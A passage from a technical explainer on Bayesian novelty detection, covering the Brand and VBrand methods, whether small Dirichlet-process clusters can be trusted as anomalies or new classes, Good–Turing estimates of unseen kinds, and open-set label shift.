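They also mislabeled some training items by swapping 12 percent of the labels between the second and third classes. They generated 100 data sets for each combination and compared Brand with AMDA, which does not handle noise, and with the inductive version of RAEDDA, which handles it by trimming.

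The table gives averages for the version with the larger new classes. Precision is the fraction of observations flagged as unfamiliar that came from new classes. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two partitions agree on which pairs of observations belong together. It is corrected for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the score expected from random clusters. "Ordinary estimates" means Brand without the robust step in stage one. Both rows for Brand use a strong prior.

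| Method | Precision, correct labels | Precision, some wrong labels | Accuracy on known classes, some wrong labels | Adjusted Rand index, some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDA | 0.998 | 0.519 | 0.562 | 0.814 |
| RAEDDA | 0.934 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.924 |
| Brand, ordinary estimates | 0.997 | 0.400 | 0.309 | 0.931 |
| Brand, robust estimates | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.930 |

The robust step matters because, without it, wrong labels stretch the second and third classes towards each other. If 12 percent of the items labelled as one class come from the other, the estimated standard deviation on each measurement rises from 1 to about 2.8. A new component with a standard deviation of 1 then fits the test data much better than the distorted known class does, so the model creates both classes again in its unfamiliar component. The figures in the third row are almost exactly what would result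 if the model flagged every member of those two classes as unfamiliar and classified everything else correctly.

The size rule would not catch this failure either. The two recreated classes have 200 and 250 members, more than any of the real new classes, so they would be rated the most likely to be new even though they aren't. Denti and colleagues suggest that such a result could at least make the user suspect the training labels.

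RAEDDA's lower precision with correct labels comes from its trimming quota. The paper reports that Brand always had a higher adjusted Rand index than its competitors, but the supplement shows a small exception. With correct labels, AMDA scored 0.932 and the four settings of Brand scored between 0.927 and 0.930. The gap is too small to matter, but it means that Brand outperformed AMDA in this study only on difficult training data.

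### No reported figure scores the size rule

None of these measures tests whether the size rule labels clusters correctly. Precision counts an observation as correctly flagged if it came from any of the four new classes, whatever cluster it ended up in. Accuracy on the known classes doesn't cover the unfamiliar clusters, and the posterior probability of being unfamiliar is computed before the size rule is applied. The simulated test sets also contained no noise, so the rule had no anomalies to identify.

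The adjusted Rand index comes closest because it depends on how the unfamiliar observations are grouped, but it doesn't reflect what people call the groups. If Brand puts the ten members of the seventh class in their own cluster, the index is the same whether the user then declares a new class or discards all ten.

The index would also barely change if the small class were lost. If a partition is perfect except that it merges the seventh class with a new class of 100, the index falls from 1 to 0.993. In the version where the seventh class has one member, merging it with a class of 50 gives an index of 0.9997. The index is similarly insensitive to wrong labels on a larger scale. Brand with ordinary estimates has the highest index in the table, although it treated two known classes as new.

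The supplement reports no score for the rule either, but it has some indirect evidence. In one experiment, Denti and colleagues gave the classes ten measurements, four of which were useless for telling them apart, and tried eight combinations of settings. Only $\gamma$ made a noticeable difference. When it was 1, the members of the small seventh class usually merged into another component, and when it was 5, they were more likely to get their own. The size rule may therefore never be applied to a small new class, because whether the class gets its own cluster depends on the $\gamma$ that the user chose earlier.

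Another experiment in the supplement tested Brand on 300 simulated curves, 50 from each of three known and three new classes. With the recommended settings, Brand recovered all six classes perfectly. With a much looser prior for the unfamiliar clusters and the noisiest of the three data sets, it put 47 curves from a new class and all 50 from a known class in one cluster. It also produced three surplus clusters, with one, one and two members. Under the size rule, the cluster of 97 would be a new class, though more than half of its curves came from a known one, and the four curves in the surplus clusters would be anomalies, though they all came from real classes. The supplement presents these clusters as a reason to choose the prior carefully and doesn't apply the size rule to them.

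Loose priors for the known classes did even more damage. All 150 curves from the known classes moved to the unfamiliar component, and in two of the three data sets a new class took the place of a known one. Heavy-tailed classes caused a milder problem, with extreme but genuine observations forming extra one-member clusters.

A proper test would need data sets that contain both noise and new classes of various sizes, and would count how often each kind of cluster is identified correctly. The meat spectra are the only data in the paper that contain both, and they provide just two clusters.

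### A faster version for large data sets

Because MCMC is slow, Benedetti, Boniardi and colleagues (2022), including two of Brand's three developers, Cappozzo and Denti, replaced it with variational inference in *Variational Inference for Semiparametric Bayesian Novelty Detection in Large Datasets*. Variational inference uses optimization instead of simulation. Their version, VBrand, approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution in which the unknown quantities are independent. It adjusts one part of this distribution at a time until the fit stops improving. It also limits the stick-breaking to a fixed number of pieces, so the user has to set a maximum number of unfamiliar clusters after all, although many can stay empty.

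On simulated data with five classes, three of them new, VBrand was about 100 times as fast as the MCMC version. MCMC was more accurate with two measurements per observation, but its results deteriorated quickly as Benedetti and colleagues added uninformative measurements, up to a total of ten, while VBrand's remained good. An approximation can be more accurate than MCMC because a simulation can fail to explore a complicated posterior in the rounds available.

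VBrand's tests are even less informative about small classes than Brand's. In the adapted version of the original simulation, the seventh class has 60 members in a test set of 1,000 instead of 10 in 950. Another experiment includes a relatively rare new class, with 100 members among 9,950 observations. This class has the same centre as a known class but is more spread out, so many of its members lie where the known class does. For this experiment, Benedetti and colleagues report the adjusted Rand index for the whole partition and a score that combines precision and recall (the fraction of relevant items found), but neither shows what happened to the rare class.

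Benedetti and colleagues also applied VBrand to satellite images of soil, with 36 measurements per observation. The training set had 3,486 observations of four soil types, and the test set had 2,000 observations that included two further types, cotton crop and soil with vegetation stubble. Most laptops could not have run the MCMC version on these data. VBrand took a few seconds per run, so they ran it from 200 random starting points and kept the best fit. VBrand found both types missing from the training set, although it often confused damp grey soil with drier and wetter grey soil.

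VBrand also produced some small unfamiliar clusters, and Benedetti and colleagues interpret two of them as outliers that may deserve further investigation. They are applying the size rule here, again without stating a cutoff. The labels in the data give the soil type of each observation but not whether the measurement was faulty, so they can't be used to confirm this interpretation.

### Later methods add conditions or drop the noise

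Recent work has brought the Dirichlet process into neural networks and handles noise in different ways. In *Adapt via Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) start from a trained image classifier whose training data are no longer available. They measure how closely each new image's features match the classifier's stored direction for each known class, and use this to separate images that are probably known from uncertain ones. A Dirichlet process mixture then assigns each uncertain image to a known class or a newly formed unknown class, using the probably known images as a guide. The method has no category for anomalies, so a corrupted photograph must be placed in an existing class or form a new one. AMDA had the same problem with the lone malformed moth.

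Pisante and Formentin (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space*, keep the size rule but no longer rely on it alone. Their system sorts requests to a dialogue program by intent, meaning what the user wants. It collects requests that fit no known intent and fits a Dirichlet process mixture to them. A cluster $C_k$ becomes a new intent only if

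$$|C_k|\ge n_{\min},\qquad \bar\ell_k\ge\tau_\ell,\qquad \bar\sigma_k\le\tau_\sigma,$$

where $\bar\ell_k$ measures how densely its members are packed and $\bar\sigma_k$ is their average uncertainty, as estimated by the network that encodes the requests. The extra conditions are supposed to keep out isolated outliers and fragments that happen to be large enough.

In a trial where new intents arrived in two batches, 84 to 88 percent of the requests the system flagged as new really were new, and it found 51 to 57 percent of all the new ones. However, the adjusted Rand index was close to 0, so the clusters barely matched the true intents overall. Pisante and Formentin say this is because the system accepts only its most reliable clusters and leaves the rest of the new requests unsorted.

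Caution can explain the missing intents, but not the poor quality of some clusters that the system accepted. Pisante and Formentin report the purity of the accepted clusters, which is the share of a cluster's members that belong to its most common true intent. Purity was 91 to 97 percent in the best clusters but only 19 to 60 percent in the more mixed ones. A cluster could therefore meet the conditions for size, density and uncertainty even when about four in five of its requests did not belong to the main intent.

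## Whether small clusters can be trusted

The size rule labels the members of a small cluster as anomalies. This makes sense if the cluster formed because those observations are odd, but a clustering method can also produce small clusters as artefacts, from data that contain nothing odd. An ecologist should set true anomalies aside but return the members of an artefact, which are ordinary moths, to their class.

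### One bell curve, more than one cluster

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, studied a Dirichlet process mixture, the kind of model Brand uses for unfamiliar observations, in what may be the simplest possible case. All the data come from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the right answer is one cluster. The model's components are normal distributions with the correct standard deviation, its base measure is the same standard normal distribution, and its concentration parameter $\gamma$ is 1. They prove that the posterior probability of a single cluster nevertheless goes to 0 as the data accumulate.

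The prior expects more clusters in larger samples, which seems an obvious explanation. In a longer paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison argue that the main reason is the cluster sizes that the prior favours. Given that there are $t$ clusters, the prior probability that they have sizes $a_1,\dots,a_t$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{a_1a_2\cdots a_t}.$$

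This is largest when some clusters are tiny. When the prior divides 1,000 observations into two clusters, the smaller one has ten or fewer members 39 percent of the time.

The data do little to correct this. In the standard normal example, splitting off an observation at the mean multiplies the odds by about 0.7, and splitting off one that is three standard deviations out multiplies them by about 6.7. Over a large sample these factors average out to roughly 1, which leaves the prior odds almost unchanged:

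$$\frac{P(k\text{ observations split off})}{P(\text{no split})}\approx\frac{n}{k(n-k)}\approx\frac{1}{k}\quad\text{for small }k.$$

Counting all the ways to do it, splitting off one observation is about as probable as no split, splitting off two is half as probable, and splitting off three is a third as probable. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit as the sample grows, so the probability of no split keeps falling.

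The longer paper covers many other distributions, including Gaussians with several measurements, and mixtures with any finite number of components. In all these cases, the posterior probability of the true number of components doesn't approach 1 as long as $\gamma$ is fixed. This result matters to biologists, who had used software based on such a model to infer the number of populations in species such as avocados and geckos.

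Still, the simplest case favours splitting unusually strongly, because the base measure places new clusters exactly where the data already are. In the moth example, the base measure is ten times as wide as a species. Splitting off any one of the ten newcomers around 38 mm is then only about a tenth as probable as keeping all ten together if $\gamma$ is 1, and about half as probable if $\gamma$ is 5.

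### The extra clusters hold a small share of the data

Miller and Harrison's theorems concern the number of clusters and don't establish how large the extra ones are. In their simulations with four true components, a typical partition had four dominant clusters and a couple of tiny ones.

Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, shows that if the data come from $K$ components, the posterior has $K$ large clusters, one for each. The share of observations outside these clusters shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. The total number of clusters grows with $\log n$, at least when $\gamma$ is large enough. Ascolani therefore regards the inconsistency as a peculiarity of counting clusters, since the partition as a whole is close to the truth.

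The number of observations in extra clusters can grow even as their share of the sample shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, $1/\sqrt{n}$ allows about 100 stray observations in a sample of 10,000 and 1,000 in a sample of a million. This is an upper limit for all the extra clusters combined, so it doesn't show that any single cluster gets that large. But it favours a relative cutoff for the size rule, because a fixed minimum of, say, ten members might eventually let an artefact through. The result also assumes that the model uses exactly the right shape for the components and only has to estimate their positions and shares.

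Many users ignore tiny clusters when counting how many there are. Miller and Harrison acknowledge that this tends to help, but object that these users are abandoning the Dirichlet process model, and that it is unclear what model, if any, would justify the practice. The same objection applies to the size rule.

### How worried should users be?

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, tested how much this matters at realistic sample sizes. They simulated 50 data sets of 500 observations and 50 of 10,000. Each observation has two measurements and comes from one of four Gaussian components, with shares of 44, 30, 25 and 1 percent. The smallest component is compact and about seven units from its nearest neighbour. Its presence makes the study especially relevant here, because a good method has to keep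 this small real cluster while removing others that aren't real.

With 500 observations, the posterior was concentrated on four clusters, even though the smallest component contributed only about five observations. With 10,000, the Dirichlet process mixture tended to produce too many clusters, and in some data sets the most probable number was above four. But users normally report a single partition, and the method used to choose it mattered more here than the model. The variation of information, which Brand also uses, gave four clusters in all 50 large data sets, while a method based on the adjusted Rand index gave 161 clusters in one example. That method and the Binder loss tend to create small clusters where components overlap, whichever model produced the simulated rounds, so they can add artefacts beyond those from the model.

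Chaumeny and colleagues think the variation of information works because the extra clusters are small and their members change from round to round. The standard normal example supports this. In a sample of 1,000, an observation three standard deviations from the mean would be alone in fewer than 1 percent of rounds. The members of a compact, isolated class would be together in nearly every round. Two clusters of five can therefore differ greatly in reliability, and the co-clustering matrix shows this difference.

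This is fairly reassuring for Brand, whose final partition should contain few such artefacts. Chaumeny and colleagues likewise expect that the theoretical problem did not affect most earlier studies, particularly those that reported a summary partition.

### Three ways to get fewer extra clusters

One remedy is to estimate $\gamma$ instead of fixing it. Each additional cluster multiplies the prior probability of a partition by $\gamma$, and if $\gamma$ is fixed, this factor stays the same however much data arrive. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, put a prior on $\gamma$ and prove that the posterior can then concentrate on the true number of clusters. When it does, $\gamma$ shrinks towards 0, which makes the prior probability of extra clusters smaller and smaller.

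Their main proof requires components that have a limited range and don't overlap. For Gaussian components, it covers only the artificial case where every observation has the same value. A prior on $\gamma$ may not be a complete remedy for ordinary Gaussian data, because Chaumeny and colleagues used one and their posterior still overestimated the number of clusters with 10,000 observations. A small $\gamma$ can also make the model miss a real class, as it usually did with the seventh class in Brand's supplement.

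A second remedy replaces the Dirichlet process with a mixture of finite mixtures, which assumes a finite number of components and puts a prior on that number. If the component shapes are correct, the posterior settles on the true number. In the usual version, all ways of dividing the data between two clusters of given sizes are equally probable before any data are seen, so the prior chance that the smaller cluster has ten or fewer of 1,000 observations is 2 percent, compared with 39 percent under the Dirichlet process. Chaumeny and colleagues recommend this model for its better theory, although they found that the two models often give very similar results.

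The third remedy adjusts the model's output without changing the model. Guha, Ho and Nguyen proposed the Merge-Truncate-Merge algorithm in *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling* (2019). It merges components with nearly the same parameters, then removes those with a very small share of the mixture and adds their share to a nearby remaining component. The cutoff shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate given by the theory, but the user has to choose a constant $c$ that scales the cutoff.

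Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, tried the algorithm on simulated data with three components, using a model that allowed up to ten. Without merging, and with one common prior setting, the average number of clusters rose from 4.9 with 20 observations to 8.7 with 20,000. With merging, some value of $c$ gave three clusters at every sample size. Other values left extra clusters, and values too large removed every cluster. Since there is no formula for $c$, Alamichel and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and looking for a plateau where the number of clusters stays constant. If there is no plateau, they advise collecting more data.

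Merging handles artefacts correctly, unlike the size rule, because it returns the members of a discarded cluster to a neighbouring one instead of labelling them anomalies. But it would also put a malformed moth or a real class with three members into the nearest large class.

### When the model has the wrong shape for a class

So far, the model's assumed shape for each class has been correct. Real classes are rarely perfect bell curves, and this causes a more serious problem.

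Suppose the wing lengths of the largest moth species still average 32 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, but have a longer tail on the right (a gamma distribution with a skewness of 1). Among 1,000 of these moths, about ten will have wings longer than 35 mm, where a bell curve predicts one or two. A mixture of bell curves can fit the surplus with an extra component. The size rule then classifies the moths in the resulting cluster as anomalies if the cluster is small and as a new species if it is large, even though they all belong to the largest species.

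More data make this worse. In a sample of 10,000, about 100 moths exceed 35 mm, and as the sample grows further, their share stays the same while their number eventually passes any fixed minimum. Miller and Dunson showed this effect in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) with two skewed groups, for which the standard model used more and more Gaussian components as the sample grew. The extra clusters can also be large. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) reports a test with 2,000 observations from three skewed groups, in which a Dirichlet process mixture of Gaussians produced five clusters even after every component with a share of 10 percent or less was removed. That cutoff is far stricter than anyone looking for rare classes could use.

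A prior on the number of components doesn't help. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that if the component shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to 0 as the data grows. In one of their simulations, drawing 1 percent of the data from a distribution with a different shape was enough to cause this. They also applied a Gaussian mixture to gene activity in mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the mixture found the accepted number of cell types, but the number rose as they added more cells.

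A good summary doesn't help much either. Chaumeny and colleagues repeated their large simulation with Gaussians that could stretch along each measurement but not tilt, although one of the true components was tilted. They then fitted both kinds of Gaussian to 3,005 of the mouse cells. The table shows the number of clusters according to the variation of information.

| Data | True groups | Gaussians that can tilt | Gaussians that cannot tilt |
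|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10,000 observations | 4 | 4 | Usually 7 |
| Mouse brain cells | 7 | 8 or 9 | 14 to 19 |

In the simulation, four components together fitted the data from the tilted one. These pieces appear in round after round because they improve the fit, so checking for stability can identify artefacts of the Dirichlet process but not these pieces. Chaumeny and colleagues note that the pieces mostly subdivide true groups, so the results remain interpretable. That may be good enough for a biologist exploring cell types, but someone who adds every large unfamiliar cluster to a classifier as a new class would split one class into several.

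Brand has some protection, because it assigns moths that fit a known class well to that class rather than to an unfamiliar cluster. But moths in the tail of a skewed class don't fit it well, so they can still end up there.

### Allowing for imperfect shapes

More flexible cluster shapes reduce the problem. *Hierarchical shot-noise Cox process mixtures for clustering across groups* (2025) lets several Gaussians form one cluster. On three simulated pairs of skewed groups, its clusters agreed with the best possible assignment at adjusted Rand indices of 0.999, 0.983 and 0.839. Cai and colleagues note that a more complex shape is still unlikely to be exactly right, so the divergence may return with enough data.

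Miller and Dunson's alternative, called coarsening, assumes only that the data are close to what the model predicts. In practice, it raises the likelihood of each of the $N$ observations to the power $a/(N+a)$, where a smaller $a$ allows a worse fit. This weakens the evidence for spurious clusters, but also for small real classes. If $a$ is 500 and there are 10,000 observations, each counts for about a twentieth of its usual weight, so ten moths from a new class together count for about half of one observation at full weight.

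Coarsening also applies one tolerance to the whole mixture. Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, found that it coped with two equally skewed groups but split the more skewed one when they differed. They measure the misfit of each component separately. A later version, from Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, chooses the smallest number of components $K$ that minimises

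$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,D_k-\rho),$$

where $D_k$ is the discrepancy between component $k$ and the data assigned to it, and $\rho$ is the discrepancy that the user will tolerate. A component that fits within the tolerance adds nothing to the sum, so there is no reward for splitting it further. The method finds the right number in large samples if $\rho$ is right and no smaller number of components fits nearly as well.

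The ecologist can't estimate $\rho$ from the data alone, because one species with a skewed distribution and two overlapping species with bell-shaped distributions can produce the same wing lengths. She could estimate $\rho$ from the labelled moths, by checking how far each known species departs from a bell curve, and assume that new species are about as irregular.

### What follows for the size rule

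Discarding tiny clusters is a sensible way to avoid reporting false classes. The extra clusters in a Dirichlet process mixture hold a small share of the data, as do many of the clusters created by a poor summary. Discarding them fails mainly when a class doesn't have the shape the model assumes, because the model can split that class into large clusters.

The other half of the rule, that the members of a tiny cluster are anomalies, has much weaker support. Suppose the ten moths in the tail of the skewed species fall into small unfamiliar clusters, along with the malformed moth and the typing slip. Under the size rule, all 12 count as anomalies, though ten are healthy, correctly measured moths. If the ecologist deletes all 12, she makes the species look less variable than it is, and the next classifier will reject even more of its large members. A tiny cluster may also contain the first few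 examples of a real class.

A tiny cluster is better labelled "unresolved" by default. The ecologist can check whether its members stay together across rounds and across several values of $\gamma$, and whether the cluster still appears when she allows skewed shapes. She can also check whether a gap separates the cluster from the known classes, as it does for the newcomers but not for the moths just above 35 mm. These checks help identify artefacts, but a malformed moth would pass them all as easily as the first member of a new species. To call a moth faulty, she needs evidence such as a broken wing or an error in the written record.

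## Why the first examples are ambiguous and what a larger sample adds

The obvious way to tell whether a tiny cluster is a new class or noise is to wait for more data. In the evolving ecosystem that Denti and colleagues describe, a new species looks like noise at first and can be recognized as a class later.

In the meantime, the ecologist has caught more moths, and the species may also have become more common. If she catches 500 moths a year, and the species' share of the catch starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year, she should expect 15 or 16 specimens in total after five years, compared with two or three if the share had stayed at 0.1 percent. But a larger sample helps even when the share stays the same.

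### How much two or three similar moths prove

Suppose 5 percent of the trap's records are noise, spread evenly over 100 regions where no known species falls. Each region covers about as wide a range of measurements as one species does. Before looking at the catch, the ecologist thinks there is an even chance that a new species is present. If one is, it makes up 1 percent of the records and could be in any of the regions.

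She catches 100 moths, and five of them are unfamiliar. If a region contains $k$ of the five, then

$$\frac{P(\text{new species in this region})}{P(\text{no new species})}\approx\frac{1}{100}\times 0.37\times 21^{k}.$$

The first factor is there because the species could be in any of 100 regions. The second is the chance that a species with a 1 percent share is absent from 100 moths. The 21 comes from comparing the share of records that the region receives with the new species (1.05 percent) and without it (0.05 percent). After allowing for the possibility that the species is in some other region, the results are:

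| Largest group among the five unfamiliar moths | Chance that this group's region has a new species |
|---|---|
| 1 (all five in different regions) | 4 percent for each region |
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 96 percent |
| 4 | 99.8 percent |

Noise alone should produce about five lone records in a catch of this size, so a lone moth is very weak evidence of a new class. Noise seldom puts three records in the same region, so a third moth there makes the evidence much stronger.

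The first example is much less ambiguous in clean data. If only 0.1 percent of records were noise and the catch contained one unfamiliar moth, it would have about a 73 percent chance of belonging to a new species.

### How long a class takes to reach a cutoff

Users of the size rule don't calculate such odds. They pick a minimum number of members, say ten. If a class has share $s$, the chance that a sample of $n$ observations contains at least ten of its members is

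$$P(\text{at least }10)=1-\sum_{j=0}^{9}\binom{n}{j}s^{j}(1-s)^{n-j}.$$

The chance of recognizing a real class with a 1 percent share is about 3 percent at 500 observations, 54 percent at 1,000 and over 99 percent at 2,000. With 500 moths, the ecologist would almost certainly dismiss a real species, and with 1,000 they would be about as likely to dismiss it as to recognize it.

She needs about 1,600 moths to be 95 percent sure of getting ten members, or about 16,000 if the class makes up 0.1 percent of the moths.

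These figures assume that the method flags every member of the class as unfamiliar and puts them all in one cluster. Brand flagged only 80 percent of the wheat kernels from the missing variety. At that rate, the chance of flagging at least ten members in 1,000 observations falls from 54 to 28 percent.

### Noise accumulates too

A group of records that grows with the sample may still be noise, because a larger sample also contains more noise. If 5 percent of records are noise spread evenly over 100 regions, each region receives an average of 0.5 noisy records in a sample of 1,000 and ten in a sample of 20,000. In the larger sample, about half of the regions reach the cutoff of ten by chance. If the clustering method treats each region as a cluster, the ecologist gets one real species and about 54 false ones.

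The alternative is a relative cutoff, which requires a cluster to hold a certain fraction of all the unfamiliar observations. The new species makes up about 17 percent of these observations at any sample size, because it is 1 percent of the data and unfamiliar observations are 6 percent. Each noise region makes up less than 1 percent of the unfamiliar observations, so a cutoff of 5 percent lies between the two. The table compares this cutoff with the fixed cutoff of ten.

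| Moths caught | Chance that the new species has 10 members | Noise regions with 10 or more | Members needed for 5 percent of the unfamiliar moths | Noise regions that reach 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 percent | 0 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 54 percent | 0 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | Over 99 percent | 0 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100 percent | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| 20,000 | Nearly 100 percent | 54 | 60 | 0 |

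The fixed cutoff works well at 2,000 moths but fails in much smaller and much larger samples. The relative cutoff works in large samples but is too lenient in small ones, where 5 percent of the unfamiliar moths may be only two moths.

A relative cutoff also makes the decision about one class depend on the others. Suppose a second new species arrives and makes up 20 percent of the catch. Unfamiliar moths are now 26 percent of the data, and the first new species makes up only 3.8 percent of them. In a sample of 20,000, it still has 200 members, but the cutoff has risen to 260, so the ecologist would dismiss a species she had already recognised.

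She could avoid this by comparing each cluster with the amount of noise she expects in one region. In this example, a cutoff of four members at 500 moths, five at 1,000 and 23 at 20,000 keeps the chance of any false class at 3 percent or less. The real species would have a 74 percent chance of passing at 500 moths and 97 percent at 1,000, far better than with the fixed cutoff. The arrival of a common species wouldn't change this. But the method works only if she knows roughly how much noise there is and the noise is spread evenly.

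### What singletons reveal about kinds not yet caught

A sample contains useful information about new classes even before any of them forms a recognisable cluster. Suppose the ecologist sorts the whole catch into kinds, without having to name them. Kinds that appear only once are called singletons. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next moth is of a kind not yet caught is

$$\hat P(\text{next is a new kind})=\frac{f_1}{n},$$

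where $f_1$ is the number of singletons and $n$ is the sample size. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War.

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, repeat Good's intuitive argument for this estimate. If one more moth arrives and belongs to a new kind, it is a singleton in the enlarged sample. The order of arrival shouldn't matter, so the last moth is as likely to be a singleton as any other, and that probability is the fraction of moths that are singletons.

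If 12 of 1,000 moths are singletons, about 1.2 percent of future moths should belong to species the trap has not caught yet. The estimate doesn't show whether that 1.2 percent is one species or fifty.

The same reasoning gives the average share of the kinds that have appeared $r$ times, which is $(r+1)f_{r+1}/(nf_r)$. If four kinds appeared twice, the 12 singletons have an average share of 2 × 4/(1,000 × 12), or about 0.07 percent. Dividing one specimen by 1,000 moths would give 0.1 percent, which is too high because the sample happened to include these kinds and missed others just as rare. The ecologist would have to catch about 15,000 moths to expect ten of a kind with a 0.07 percent share, so she can estimate in advance how long she may have to wait.

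### Errors that look like rare species

Noise distorts this estimate. If every faulty record looks like a separate species, 5 percent noise adds about 1,000 singletons to a sample of 20,000. The estimate then never falls much below 5 percent, even after the trap has caught every species in the area. It correctly predicts that 5 percent of future records will look new, but those records will be faulty ones rather than new species.

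Microbiologists have this problem on a large scale because they identify species by reading DNA, and a misread sequence can look like a new species. Chiu and Chao simulated communities of 2,000 species, both without errors and with one reading in ten wrong. The number of singletons (species seen only once) eventually fell as the error-free sample grew, because second specimens turned up, but it kept rising when there were errors. A plot of singletons against sample size can therefore reveal noise that nobody could identify in any single record.

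They also estimate how many singletons are real. Their method assumes that errors create singletons but seldom make the same false species twice, so the numbers of kinds seen two, three and four times are still reliable. From these, the estimated number of real singletons is

$$\hat f_1=\frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3}+2f_2\left(\frac{f_2}{3f_3}-\frac{f_3}{4f_4}\right).$$

The first term is a lower bound, and the second corrects its bias with a version of the Good–Turing formula. Chiu and Chao applied it to viral DNA from pig faeces and from reclaimed water. The percentages below follow from their counts.

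| | Pig faeces | Reclaimed water |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 9,988 | 9,973 |
| Singletons observed | 8,025 | 7,986 |
| Singletons estimated to be real | 2,831 | 2,105 |
| Chance that the next sequence is a new kind, uncorrected | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| The same, corrected | 59 percent | 51 percent |
| Estimated number of kinds, uncorrected | 62,057 | 70,299 |
| The same, corrected | 10,261 | 7,134 |

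The correction reduces the estimated number of kinds by a factor of six in one sample and nearly ten in the other. It also changes which sample looks more diverse.

In the pig sample, about 5,200 of the 8,025 singletons are probably errors, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, a study of insect DNA, removes the calculated surplus at random. That is reasonable for measuring diversity, but someone looking for new species would lose real first specimens along with the errors.

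The formula also needs plenty of data. If ten kinds appear twice, ten appear three times and one appears four times, it estimates about −37 real singletons. The insect study had to adjust the method for sparse samples because of such negative results.

### Estimating without sorting into kinds

Sorting observations into kinds is difficult when the boundaries between kinds are unknown. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, uses distances between observations instead. The user picks a radius $r$ and counts the observations that lie further than $r$ from all the others. The fraction of the sample that these make up estimates the chance that the next observation will be further than $r$ from everything seen so far.

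With a radius of 1 mm, the malformed 44 mm moth and the 2.6 mm record both count as isolated. The first member of the fourth species also counts, until a second arrives within 1 mm of it. With a radius of 0.2 mm, all three newcomers in the original catch would count as isolated, because the closest two are 0.3 mm apart.

Maurer proves that the typical (root-mean-square) error of this estimate is at most $\sqrt{7/n}$ for any distribution. This bound is about 8 percentage points for 1,000 observations and falls to 1 point at 70,000. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the guarantee alone is too weak to help with a class that makes up 1 percent of the data.

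A better way to show that little remains unseen, also from Maurer, is to count how many recent observations were further than $r$ from every earlier one. If there were none among the last 1,000 moths, the ecologist can conclude that less than 1 percent of the population is further than $r$ from every moth in her sample. By Maurer's bound, this procedure has at most a 3 percent chance of leading her to a false conclusion.

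It is harder to predict how much a typical sample of a given size will leave unseen. In Maurer's counterexample, nearly all observations lie on the surface of a sphere with very many dimensions, where almost any two are far apart. A few lie at the centre, which is close enough to all the others for them to count as seen once the sample includes it. Until then, nearly everything is unseen. If a sample has an even chance of including the centre, its size is little help in predicting how much it will leave unseen.

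### Estimating the unseen share

A fourth species with 200 moths in the test set counts towards the unseen share, which covers classes that are absent from the training data. It adds nothing to the Good–Turing estimate, which concerns kinds that have not yet appeared in the sample.

Researchers estimate the unseen share by comparing the test data with the labelled training data. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) introduced the standard version of this problem. It allows known classes to become more or less common between training and test data, and a new class to appear, but assumes that the distribution of examples within each known class stays the same. The test data are then a mixture of the known classes and an unfamiliar part, as in Brand's model.

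Labelled examples show what the known classes look like, but the share and the distribution of the new class are both unknown, and more data alone cannot determine them. Suppose the fourth species makes up 1 percent of the moths. The data would fit equally well with a "new class" that makes up 10.9 percent and consists of the fourth species plus a tenth of all the ordinary moths. Both accounts imply the same distribution of wing lengths, so a sample of a million moths would not distinguish them any better than a sample of a hundred.

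The smaller class seems the sensible choice, but it is the right one only under certain conditions. Garg and colleagues prove that either of two is enough:

- **Strong positivity** means that every known class has some region of its own, where neither the new class nor any other known class ever occurs.
- **Separability** means that the new class never occurs where the known classes do, and that no known class's distribution is a combination of the others.

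With strong positivity, the calculation is simple. About 68 percent of moths in the largest species have wings between 31 and 33 mm. If only that species occurs in this range, and 17 percent of the test catch falls there, the species makes up 17/0.68, or 25 percent, of the catch. The ecologist does the same for the other known species, and whatever remains is the unseen share. But if the fourth species averaged 31 mm, nearly half of its moths would fall in the same range, and she would count them as members of the largest species.

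Garg and colleagues found that making a separate estimate for each known class works poorly when there are many classes, because the errors add up. Their method, PULSE, first estimates only the relative sizes of the known classes and resamples the training data to match. It then makes a single comparison between the resampled data and the test data. The table gives the average error in the estimated unseen share, in percentage points.

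| Data | Separate estimate for each known class | PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 categories | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Skin diseases | 31.3 | 4.3 |
| Tumour cells | 5.9 | 5.4 |

PULSE was the most accurate method in most of the tests, though not with the 100 categories, where a plain classifier trained to tell training data from test data was off by only 4.6 points. In these tests, new classes made up between 22 and 64 percent of the data. An error of 4 or 5 points is tolerable at those shares, but it would hide a class with a 1 percent share.

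### A model that allows new and known classes to overlap

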